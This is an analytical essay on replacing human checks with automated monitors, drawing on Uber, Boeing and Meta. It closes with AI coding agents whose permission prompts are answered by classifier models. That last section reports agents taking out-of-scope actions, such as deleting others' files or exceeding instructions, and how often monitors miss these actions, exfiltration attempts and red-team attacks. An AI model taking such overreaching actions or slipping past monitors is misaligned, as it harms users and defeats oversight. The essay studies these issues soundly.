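The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and called it "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. Complacency could explain why she was watching television at the wheel, which might otherwise look like plain misconduct. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the agency noted that people are more likely to become complacent the better an automated system works. Other operators broke the phone rule too. Uber caught 18 of them using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it checked the video from its in-car cameras infrequently.

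The agency concluded that by removing the tagger, Uber had increased the demands on the driver and taken away a layer of safety. It did not conclude that a second person would have saved Herzberg. Two people can become complacent together, but it seems very unlikely that a driver would watch a show for a whole trip beside a colleague whose job is to watch the road.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it added an automated monitor but this time kept the full human check. Each car carried two people, with the passenger watching the road as a backup. A camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours of a shift behind the wheel, with a break after two.

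### What a weak check argues for

An institution that wants to cut a human check can use all of this evidence. It can argue that if people check badly alongside a machine, the check costs money and achieves little. The check can even do harm if others rely on it. Uber's engineers left emergencies to a driver who was supposed to be watching, and they might have designed the braking differently if they had expected nobody to be watching.

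The argument supports ending a human check better than it supports reducing one. US railroads still send an inspector once a week, and the Swedish program still has a radiologist read every scan. The people who remain are as prone to lapses as before, and they have fewer colleagues to catch what they miss. Someone who knows nobody else will look may take more care, but the Tempe driver knew she was alone and still looked away from the road.

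If a hospital installs a monitor, waits a year and then measures how much its staff still catch, it may find a poor result that the monitor helped to cause. That result is a fair estimate of what the hospital would lose by dropping the human check now, but a poor guide to what staff caught before the monitor was installed or could catch with better working conditions.

The other responses are to redesign the work or to keep people in practice. Bainbridge favored both, and observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. That runs against the usual business case, in which a better machine means less spending on people. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge argued that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible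 and a failure would be unacceptable.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Airports routinely use seeded tests. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveler's bag. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it. Agencies use it mainly to train screeners and measure their individual performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or in one block halfway through. All the scattered displays contained a T, as did half of those in the block. Both versions helped students find more of the real targets,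 and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

When students searched for two different letters, however, the benefit depended on how often the planted letter matched the real one. Eye tracking showed that students were drawn toward shapes like the planted targets but did not inspect more of the display. A track inspector whose employer plants only loose bolts might get better at finding loose bolts but not other defects.

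Planted targets seem to work by making targets appear more common, which is a serious practical problem when real targets are rare. The scattered displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In the hospital experiment, the planted scans raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and Evans and colleagues thought this change was too small to affect how the radiologists read them. At realistic rates, planted targets can probably measure how well people check but not improve it much. Evans and colleagues suggested using them for routine audits.

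Many other remedies have failed in the laboratory. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues describe a more promising method, having people pick whichever item looks most like the target. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but the effect returned once people also had to decide whether the item was a real target.

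*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports more success, but inspectors will soon stop believing an employer who gives them false feedback. Bainbridge similarly objected to making a computer fail on purpose to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

The best-supported remedy for complacency is to hand some of the work back to people periodically. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats as well established that returning control to the operator from time to time prevents complacency. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. A hospital could have its radiologists read some scans without software, which would keep them in practice and show whether their skills were declining. The 1993 experiment suggests that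 giving people fewer competing tasks should also help. Both remedies take staff time, which is often what the institution hoped to save.

Automation bias needs a different remedy, because the problem is that people know the machine's recommendation before they decide. One remedy that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists is to have people record their own view first. The Swedish trial did this only partly, because it hid the software's marks at first but not its risk score. The same paper also recommends limiting what an AI agent may do without approval, so that people save their attention for decisions that need human judgment. This may well improve each remaining review, but it also means fewer reviews, and whoever sets the limits is deciding which human checks to cut.

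## Who saves when checks are cut, and can they be restored?

The cost of human checking rises with every item. If an inspector spends half an hour on each aircraft part, a factory that doubles its output needs about twice as many inspectors. An automated monitor costs a lot to buy and install but very little per extra item, so the more an institution has to check, the more it can save by replacing inspectors with a monitor.

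The savings show up in the next budget or in a count of staff hours. One such count fell by 71% on two English dementia wards. Any harm comes later, if at all. Passengers, patients or users often bear most of it, and the manager who cut the check may have changed jobs by then.

### How the decision depends on who pays

An invented company makes 100,000 items a year, 50 of them with a dangerous fault. A person checks every item, at $20 each in wages, and catches 80% of the faults. A monitor would cost $300,000 a year, including its purchase price spread over its lifetime, plus $1 per item, and would catch 60% of the faults. The monitor's chance of missing a fault is the same whether or not the person misses it. One missed fault in 50 causes a $10 million accident, so each missed fault costs $200,000 on average.

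| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Faults missed | Expected loss | Total cost | Company's cost if it bears a quarter of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | $2.0m | 10 | $2.0m | $4.0m | $2.5m |
| Person and monitor | $2.4m | 4 | $0.8m | $3.2m | $2.6m |
| Monitor only | $0.4m | 20 | $4.0m | $4.4m | $1.4m |

When everyone's losses are counted, the best choice is to add the monitor and keep the person, and the worst is to drop the person. The ranking reverses for a company that pays for only a quarter of the damage. Dropping the person saves the company more than a million dollars a year, while its customers and the public pay for most of the damage from the additional accidents.

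Once the monitor is running, keeping the person costs $2 million a year in wages and prevents another 16 missed faults, which would cause $3.2 million in losses. The company gains from keeping the person only if it bears more than 62.5% of the loss. If it bears less than a third, it won't buy the monitor unless it can drop the person. A law that made the company pay for more of the damage would change its decision, even if the technology stayed the same.

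With the monitor alone, the company should expect an accident about every two and a half years, compared with one every twelve and a half years if it also keeps the person. Even without the person, it has about a two-in-three chance of getting through the first year without an accident. Its manager could then report $2 million in savings and no accidents, although one year without an accident is very weak evidence that the cut was safe.

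Cutting a check saves time as well as wages, since work often has to wait for the person who checks it. If waiting costs the company another $5 per item, keeping the person saves the company money only if the company bears more than 78% of the loss. Speed was an explicit part of the appeal of cutting checks for both Boeing and Meta.

### Boeing's plan to remove inspections

Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require aircraft manufacturers to have procedures for inspections and tests, and to follow them once the FAA has approved them. At Boeing, this usually meant that a quality inspector signed off each job after a mechanic finished it. In late 2018 the company told the machinists' union that it would eliminate thousands of these checks. GeekWire, citing the union's newspaper, reported that Boeing expected this to affect 451 quality jobs in 2019 and perhaps as many again in 2020.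 Boeing then had just over 3,000 inspectors around Seattle.

*Boeing revamps quality control* (Gates, 2019) described the new tools. On the 787, a mechanic slid an electronic ribbon into the gaps where the wing joins the body. The ribbon took a measurement at each of 120 bolts and sent the figures directly to the shop that makes the pieces to fill the gaps. A digital wrench signaled when a nut was tight enough and recorded which nuts the mechanic had tightened.

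When Boeing introduced the ribbon, inspectors kept checking every aircraft until the data showed few defects, and only then moved to occasional checks. This is a sensible way to move from supplementing a check to replacing it. But Boeing's plan also covered jobs without new tools. Mechanics would verify more of their own work, and inspectors would look at some parts only once in every 100 or 1,000. Part of the plan therefore removed the independent check without replacing it with an automated monitor.

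Boeing's vice president of quality, Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, said inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" and that everybody had come to depend on a second person. Talking points for managers gave another reason for cutting them, that "wait time is eliminated" when mechanics verify their own work.

The 87% figure is a weaker argument for removing inspectors than it sounds. If inspectors catch 87 of every 100 defects, 13 get past them. Without inspectors all 100 get past, so mechanics would have to make 87% fewer errors to keep the number at 13. Boeing's internal data showed that defects per aircraft fell 20% from 2017 to 2018. The company said it was removing checks only from "stable" processes with few defects, and that later checks on the assembly line would remain, so the comparison overstates the danger for those jobs.

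The union also doubted the 20%. It accused Boeing of pressing inspectors to have defects fixed without recording them, then using the lower count to justify fewer inspections. The FAA had substantiated a complaint that employees reworked wiring after inspectors had accepted it and didn't record the work. Gonzalez-Beltran called such cases isolated. Whether or not the practice was common, Boeing was judging the need for inspectors partly by how many defects they recorded, and their managers wanted that number to fall.

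In public, the FAA was fairly neutral. A spokesman said in 2019 that its inspection requirements had not changed and that it would monitor Boeing's progress. Its letters to the company were much harsher, according to *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In November 2017 the agency told Boeing that it was "not acceptable" to replace inspections with "verifications", which relied on data and analytical tools instead of a physical examination. It also objected that Boeing was using lower-level documents, which the FAA did not approve, to get around FAA-approved procedures.

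In May 2021 the FAA objected again. It found no process by which Boeing determined that removing a mandatory inspection was justified. It also told Boeing that its quality staff could not accept a functional test from the paperwork alone, because they could not vouch for the data without watching the test.

Accounts differ on how much of the plan Boeing carried out. A second staff memo, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), states that Boeing eliminated 900 inspectors in 2019 and 2020. But it cites the earlier memo, which describes the 900 only as a goal. In May 2019 Boeing was still going ahead and planned to transfer the inspectors to other jobs, according to The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors*. Gates (2024), in *Boeing to add more inspectors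 and let airlines oversee factory work*, reported that union opposition and two fatal 737 MAX crashes kept Boeing from ever making the 900 cuts. Boeing (2024) says it has 20% more inspectors than in 2019.

Boeing removed inspections, and some inspectors lost their jobs. In May 2021 the machinists' union, IAM, announced that Boeing was restoring inspections and had recalled many laid-off inspectors as a result. The union didn't say how many, and Boeing may have laid some of them off because of the pandemic.

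The restored inspections included those on thousands of precisely drilled holes. In 2024 Boeing said it had reinstated every check it removed under the plan, and the FAA said Boeing had corrected the problems described in the 2021 letter. A whistleblower told the Senate subcommittee that some processes still had no quality inspection. Elizabeth Lund, then Boeing's head of quality for commercial aircraft, told accident investigators that "we have undone it" and that she didn't think the company had properly considered all the risks.

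Lund was giving evidence about the January 2024 accident in which a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) attributes the accident to poor training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, not to the inspection plan. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* links that failure to Boeing's process for removing parts, which workers did not follow consistently.

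### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had more freedom than Boeing to replace people. The *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it launches any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the privacy risks, the safeguards and what users are told. Meta must record the decision and also write a fuller report if the product presents a material risk.

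The order requires a privacy review but does not require a human to do it. It mentions "manual reviews" only as one way for Meta to monitor outside apps, and it requires the company to adjust its privacy program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* similarly describes the duty as a "privacy review" before launch. Using human reviewers was therefore apparently Meta's own choice, and the company needed no waiver to change it.

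The order does require people elsewhere. A qualified employee must be responsible for the program, and independent professionals must assess it every two years. If Meta changes a safeguard partway through that period, the assessors must evaluate the new version separately, and they can't rely mainly on what management tells them. The FTC should therefore get an outside opinion on the automated reviews.

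Meta reported in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it reviewed about 1,200 products and features a month. The company later planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents described in Allyn and Bond's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). At the 2023 volume, automating the full 90% would leave people with about 120 reviews a month.

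Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met those requirements. Human reviewers previously had to approve a product before launch, but now they review it only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team asks for their opinion.

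Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. A company that reviews more than a thousand changes a month probably reviews many trivial ones, and 90% of all its reviews could well be low-risk. But the same documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The FTC order lists products directed to minors among its examples of material privacy risk, so it is hard to call all of those reviews low-risk.

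The label also depends on what the product team writes in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger supported some automation but said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A team that doesn't recognize a new risk is unlikely to report it, and then a human reviewer may never see the product. Meta's audits could catch the missed risk if the auditors examine the product as well as the team's answers.

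The human program had problems too. An outside assessor reported "gaps and weaknesses" in how Meta organized its privacy program in 2021, well before the automation, according to the FTC's account in Insurance Journal (2023). Automated reviews don't have to be perfect to match the human program, but it's hard to know how good that program was.

Job cuts followed in October 2025. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Meta did not disclose the number, while Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put it at more than 100. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told staff that Meta had moved from manual reviews to a more automated process and no longer needed as many roles. The cuts are consistent with the claim about low-risk decisions, since routine reviews also take up staff time,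 but they mean that Meta used at least part of the saving to shrink the team rather than to give harder cases more attention.

In June 2026, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* reported that Meta planned to send more of its content and advertising reviews to language models by the end of the year. Those are separate from the privacy reviews. Meta's lawyer also told a federal judge in late 2026 that the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the company's 2020 privacy settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If Meta wins this dispute, the FTC may find it harder to add new terms, such as a requirement for human reviewers.

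Meta can still pay heavily for privacy failures, though often years later. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about its privacy practices, including after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica data scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case was not about automated reviews, but penalties that large make a company bear more of the harm, and a company that expected them would have a stronger reason to keep its reviewers. A product team launching next month may give such penalties little thought.

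### Why cuts are hard to reverse

One of Boeing's inspection cuts was reversed automatically. For some types of work, auditors watched a small random sample of jobs, and inspectors could do fewer checks as long as enough of the sampled jobs were done correctly. In the last three months of 2018, auditors watched 1,200 of 60,000 electrical grounding jobs on three aircraft models. Gates reports in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* that mechanics did 93% of the sampled jobs correctly, short of the required 95%. Inspectors then had to resume checking finished jobs until ten aircraft in a row met the standard.

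Boeing said the system had worked as designed, and it had some grounds for saying so. The shortfall was so large that sampling chance was unlikely to explain it, and the rule restored the inspections without anyone having to argue for them. The inspectors thought the shortfall showed that their checks should never have stopped. If 93% was typical, mechanics got about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs wrong. The true figure could be higher, since people tend to take more care when an auditor is watching.

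This reversion trigger worked because the auditors measured quality separately from the inspectors, and because Boeing still employed enough inspectors to resume the checks. A company that has also cut its inspectors can meet the same trigger and have nobody to do the checks.

New staff may also be less skilled than the people they replace. An FAA official told accident investigators that this was true of the people Boeing newly assigned to inspections. Another FAA manager's biggest concern about Boeing's quality systems was the talent the company had lost during the pandemic. According to The Air Current's *FAA close to reaching safety inspector target at Boeing facilities*, the FAA also needed about a year after the door plug accident to rebuild its team of inspectors assigned to Boeing from 24 to about 53.

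The cost of rehiring also changes the financial calculation. Suppose the invented company bears 70% of the loss from accidents. Keeping the person costs $2 million a year in wages and reduces the company's expected losses by $2.24 million, so it's slightly better off keeping the check. If it has already dropped the check and needs $1 million to recruit and train people again, it would take more than four years to recover that cost. The company might decide not to restore a check that it would have been better off keeping. The old wages will also appear in its budget as a new expense, which somebody has to justify.

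Other work also adjusts to the cut. Once a production schedule no longer includes time for an inspection, restoring it makes everything late. Restoring it also changes mechanics' jobs a second time. When Boeing cut inspections, its mechanics often didn't know that an inspection had ended and weren't trained to take over the responsibility, according to the union.

Finally, cutting a check can remove the evidence for restoring it. When inspectors stop looking, recorded defects fall whether or not real defects do. One Boeing inspector told Gates that a defect had not gone away but had "just stopped being documented". After a few years nobody can say how many defects the old check would have caught, so people who want it back have to argue for it without that number.

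Boeing's inspections came back partly because outsiders could see what was missing. The union won full-time representatives who could see data on where the company was removing inspections and could propose restoring them. The FAA could compare what Boeing was doing with the written procedures it had approved. Even so, resolving the problem to the FAA's satisfaction took from 2018 until 2023. Meta's reviewers had no comparable representatives and no guaranteed role under the FTC order.

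### The case for cutting

Some checks aren't worth doing, and they can harm the people who do them. Track inspectors, for example, can be injured on their rounds, though no one has shown that fewer visits would reduce injuries. An employer that doesn't pay the full cost of its inspectors' injuries may order too many inspections, just as a company that doesn't pay for accidents may order too few.

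Other checks have become rituals. If a tool measures a gap and sends the figure directly to a computer, an inspector who confirms the reading may add very little. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina factory, testified that he had seen one inspector trying to cover 50 to 100 mechanics. That inspector can hardly examine much of the work, and the signature may give others false confidence. Boeing could reasonably end such a check or hire enough inspectors to do it properly. A check's original purpose also matters. Inspectors told Gates that Boeing had introduced a check on the bolts in a lifting fixture after a bolt failed and a crane nearly dropped a fuselage panel, and had later ended the check. Such a check may look like a ritual because it finds nothing for years, yet still be worth doing.

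The best argument for cutting checks is that skilled people are scarce and could do more good elsewhere. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing safety certificates for its new aircraft so that federal inspectors could concentrate on more important work. The FAA and Boeing had issued the certificates in alternating weeks for eight months, and quality findings were comparable whoever issued them, according to the FAA (2026). The change moved a check from the regulator to the manufacturer rather than to a machine, but the reasoning about staff time is the same. The Spokesman-Review reports that Boeing also hopes eventually to drop a final check it added at a supplier after the door plug accident, once it can confirm from data that earlier inspections are catching the defects.

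Keeping human checks only for the riskiest items can be better overall than keeping every check. Suppose the invented company's monitor also scores each item for risk, and a person checks only the riskiest tenth, at a cost of $200,000. If half of the 20 faults the monitor misses are in that tenth, the person catches eight and 12 get through. The total cost is $3.0 million, compared with $3.2 million when the person checks everything. The company would also prefer this to using the monitor alone, even if it bore only a quarter of the loss.

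The cut lets through eight more faults a year than checking everything, so the people who suffer the extra accidents may not consider it much of an improvement. Its benefit also depends on whether the scores help identify the faults that the monitor misses. If those faults were spread evenly, only two of the 20 would be in the riskiest tenth, and the total cost would rise to about $4.3 million. Meta's plan to keep people for novel and complex issues relies on the same kind of sorting, using information from the product team.

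## Do people still approve what AI agents do?

Meta sorts product changes by risk and has people review only some of them. The makers of AI coding agents have begun to do the same with much smaller decisions, many of which take a person a second or two. A coding agent is an AI model that writes software by editing files and running commands on a computer. Before some of these actions, the agent shows the user a permission prompt, which usually displays the command and asks whether to run it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which make two widely used coding agents, began letting a second AI model answer most of these prompts.

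No law or regulator required the approval prompts. They were a default setting that each company chose and users could switch off. An employer could, and still can, require them internally by fixing the setting for all its staff. Otherwise, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need permission to replace the prompts, and users who dislike the replacement can switch back.

### From asking the user to asking a classifier

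Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before every file write and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative on March 24, first as a preview for customers on one business plan. In auto mode, an AI model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block an action, instead of the user. Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on July 10.

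Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the main individual and team subscriptions on August 14, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By mid-November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists a few exceptions that still started in manual mode, such as the configuration for US health data. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, which people use for much more than programming.

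The classifier checks only some of the actions users used to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because the user can review them later in version control. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its first stage decides quickly and tends to block. A second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first flagged and clears most of the false alarms. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

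A monitor replaced the person who approved commands. Edits inside the project no longer need approval from a person or a monitor, although people can still review the changes afterwards.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic starts its case by claiming that many people weren't really reviewing anything. It says users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval.

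The 97% alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue. If 99 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99%. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, but a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and a routine command gives them less to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

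Many people avoid the approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both.

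The old arrangement was therefore much weaker than "a person approves every action". Auto mode adds a monitor for users who had bypassed the checks and had none, but it replaces a working human check for users who read every prompt. In its engineering post, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for the first group and "arguably a regression" for the second. Making auto mode the default applies it to both groups.

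### One dangerous command each

Anthropic's most useful evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

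Anthropic reports that testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

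Unlike the evidence from railroads and psychiatric wards, this table lets us compare replacing human checks with a monitor and adding a monitor to them. The classifier alone stops 937 commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would stop 943, or 89.6%. People caught six of the classifier's 116 misses, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on those commands as they did overall, so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. Each extra catch would require about 175 people to answer prompts for a whole session.

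Here the case for cutting the human check is strong. In the invented track example, the monitor had to catch as large a share of all hazards as the visit it replaced. This classifier catches more than six times the share that the testers did, and it examines the same command that the person sees. The benefit of keeping the person might be even smaller than six commands, since people in the complacency experiments checked less carefully once a reliable machine was checking too.

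Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The rarity of dangerous commands probably doesn't explain the rest, because people in Wolfe's laboratory searches still found most of the rare targets. Perhaps many testers couldn't tell what the commands would do, or didn't much care what happened to a test environment.

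That second possibility limits what we can conclude from the study about people working on their own projects. Someone about to delete their employer's database has a reason for caution that a paid tester lacks. But the people who bypassed the checks in a quarter of real sessions were using their own computers, so ownership doesn't guarantee that people will be very careful.

The study also doesn't show how many dangerous commands an expert would catch. An engineer who maintains the servers and reads each command slowly might catch far more than the 13.6% that the 1,053 testers averaged. All the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the result may not carry over to a command that does harm only because of something the user knows and the classifier doesn't. The comparison also counted only catches, so a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic had earlier measured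 false blocks separately and found that the classifier stopped 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real ones.

### Would people do better with fewer prompts?

An alternative is to ask people less often and only about actions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a human reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because it uses up the reviewer's attention. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists sending every action to a person as a mistake that leads to rubber-stamping.

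This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest test is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

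| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved or denied every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the person | 10 | 53.9% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, so those participants saw fewer prompts and the prompts mattered more, but they did no better. With only 18 prompts in the first arrangement, though, nobody had much chance to get tired, so we can't tell from the study how fewer prompts would affect someone who faces hundreds.

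A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked them about. After adjustment, Yan found that this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on each action separately.

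All three groups did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the test was easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so participants didn't have to stay alert for something rare. Some of the actions were harmless enough that approving them was reasonable. For instance, more than 80% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

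The result for the model-assisted group is still awkward for anyone who wants a person to make the final decision. The model had flagged all seven actions, so every one that went ahead in that group did so because a person approved it. In the London breast screening study, pairs of readers also rejected many of the software's correct warnings. Claude Code's auto mode partly avoids this problem by blocking first, so the agent usually tries another approach before the user is asked.

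### Why the published miss rates differ so much

The classifier missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, but its miss rate in other tests ranges from about 6% to more than 50%. The highest figure comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested the agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code.

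| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Share missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, before and after fixes | 12%, then 7% | Anthropic |
| 24 actions outside the scope of deliberately vague requests | 54% | Yang and colleagues |

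Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real work. But it represents only nine of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee had denied or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating the resulting 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

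Yang and colleagues used requests that left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the agent tries to delete someone else's. On tasks like this, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of in-scope actions, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the checkers could tell in-scope actions from out-of-scope ones.

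The checkers could hardly have caught these actions, because in 132 of the 143 cases the rule that the action broke did not appear in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's checker missed 8%, Qwen Code's missed 20%, and Codex's missed between 20% and 26%. When the agents started the tasks afresh with the rule in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

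This test had no human participants, and it covers the kind of action where people have the best chance of beating a classifier. A user may know that a file belongs to a colleague even if they never said so. They would catch the mistake only if the prompt showed the owner's name and they read it. But the 384 clean runs suggest that a sentence at the start of a task can help more than a prompt at every step. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people engage more at that stage. However, real users will often leave something out, whereas the researchers took their rules from the answer key.

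### What happened in real use

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Auto mode also had the lower rate at other levels of severity.

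The 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged one in every 1,000 manual sessions and three in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Then 100,000 manual sessions would include 6.3 with serious harm, and 100,000 auto mode sessions would include 7.2. Auto mode looks safer only if its sessions are less than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. They may well be less likely to be flagged than manual ones, in which case the two percentages understate auto mode's advantage.

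The users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more severe accidents simply because more can go wrong in them. Session length probably biases the comparison the other way. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so an auto mode session may contain more work and more chances for harm. All the sessions also came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those accounts may not be typical.

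The business case is clearer. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same engineers before and after, so part of the difference may be that busier engineers adopted auto mode. If auto mode caused the full 25% increase, harm per pull request would have to fall by at least 20% to keep total harm from rising.

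Many companies also have a person review each pull request before it becomes part of the product, and this check remains after the permission prompts are removed. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends human approval for most pull requests, with deeper review for riskier ones. It also warns that agents produce work faster than people can review it and that reviewers may start approving by reflex. Removing the prompts could therefore shift the fatigue to pull request reviewers.

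Anthropic recently reported that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, but it still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The likely reason is that careful review differs from clicking through prompts. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for careful review, however, so the advice rests on judgment.

Some customers follow similar rules of their own. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks Claude's reviews of other people's code. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These users keep a human check where they think it matters, but each had to choose to do so. The default safeguard before a risky command used to be a prompt to the user and is now the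 classifier.

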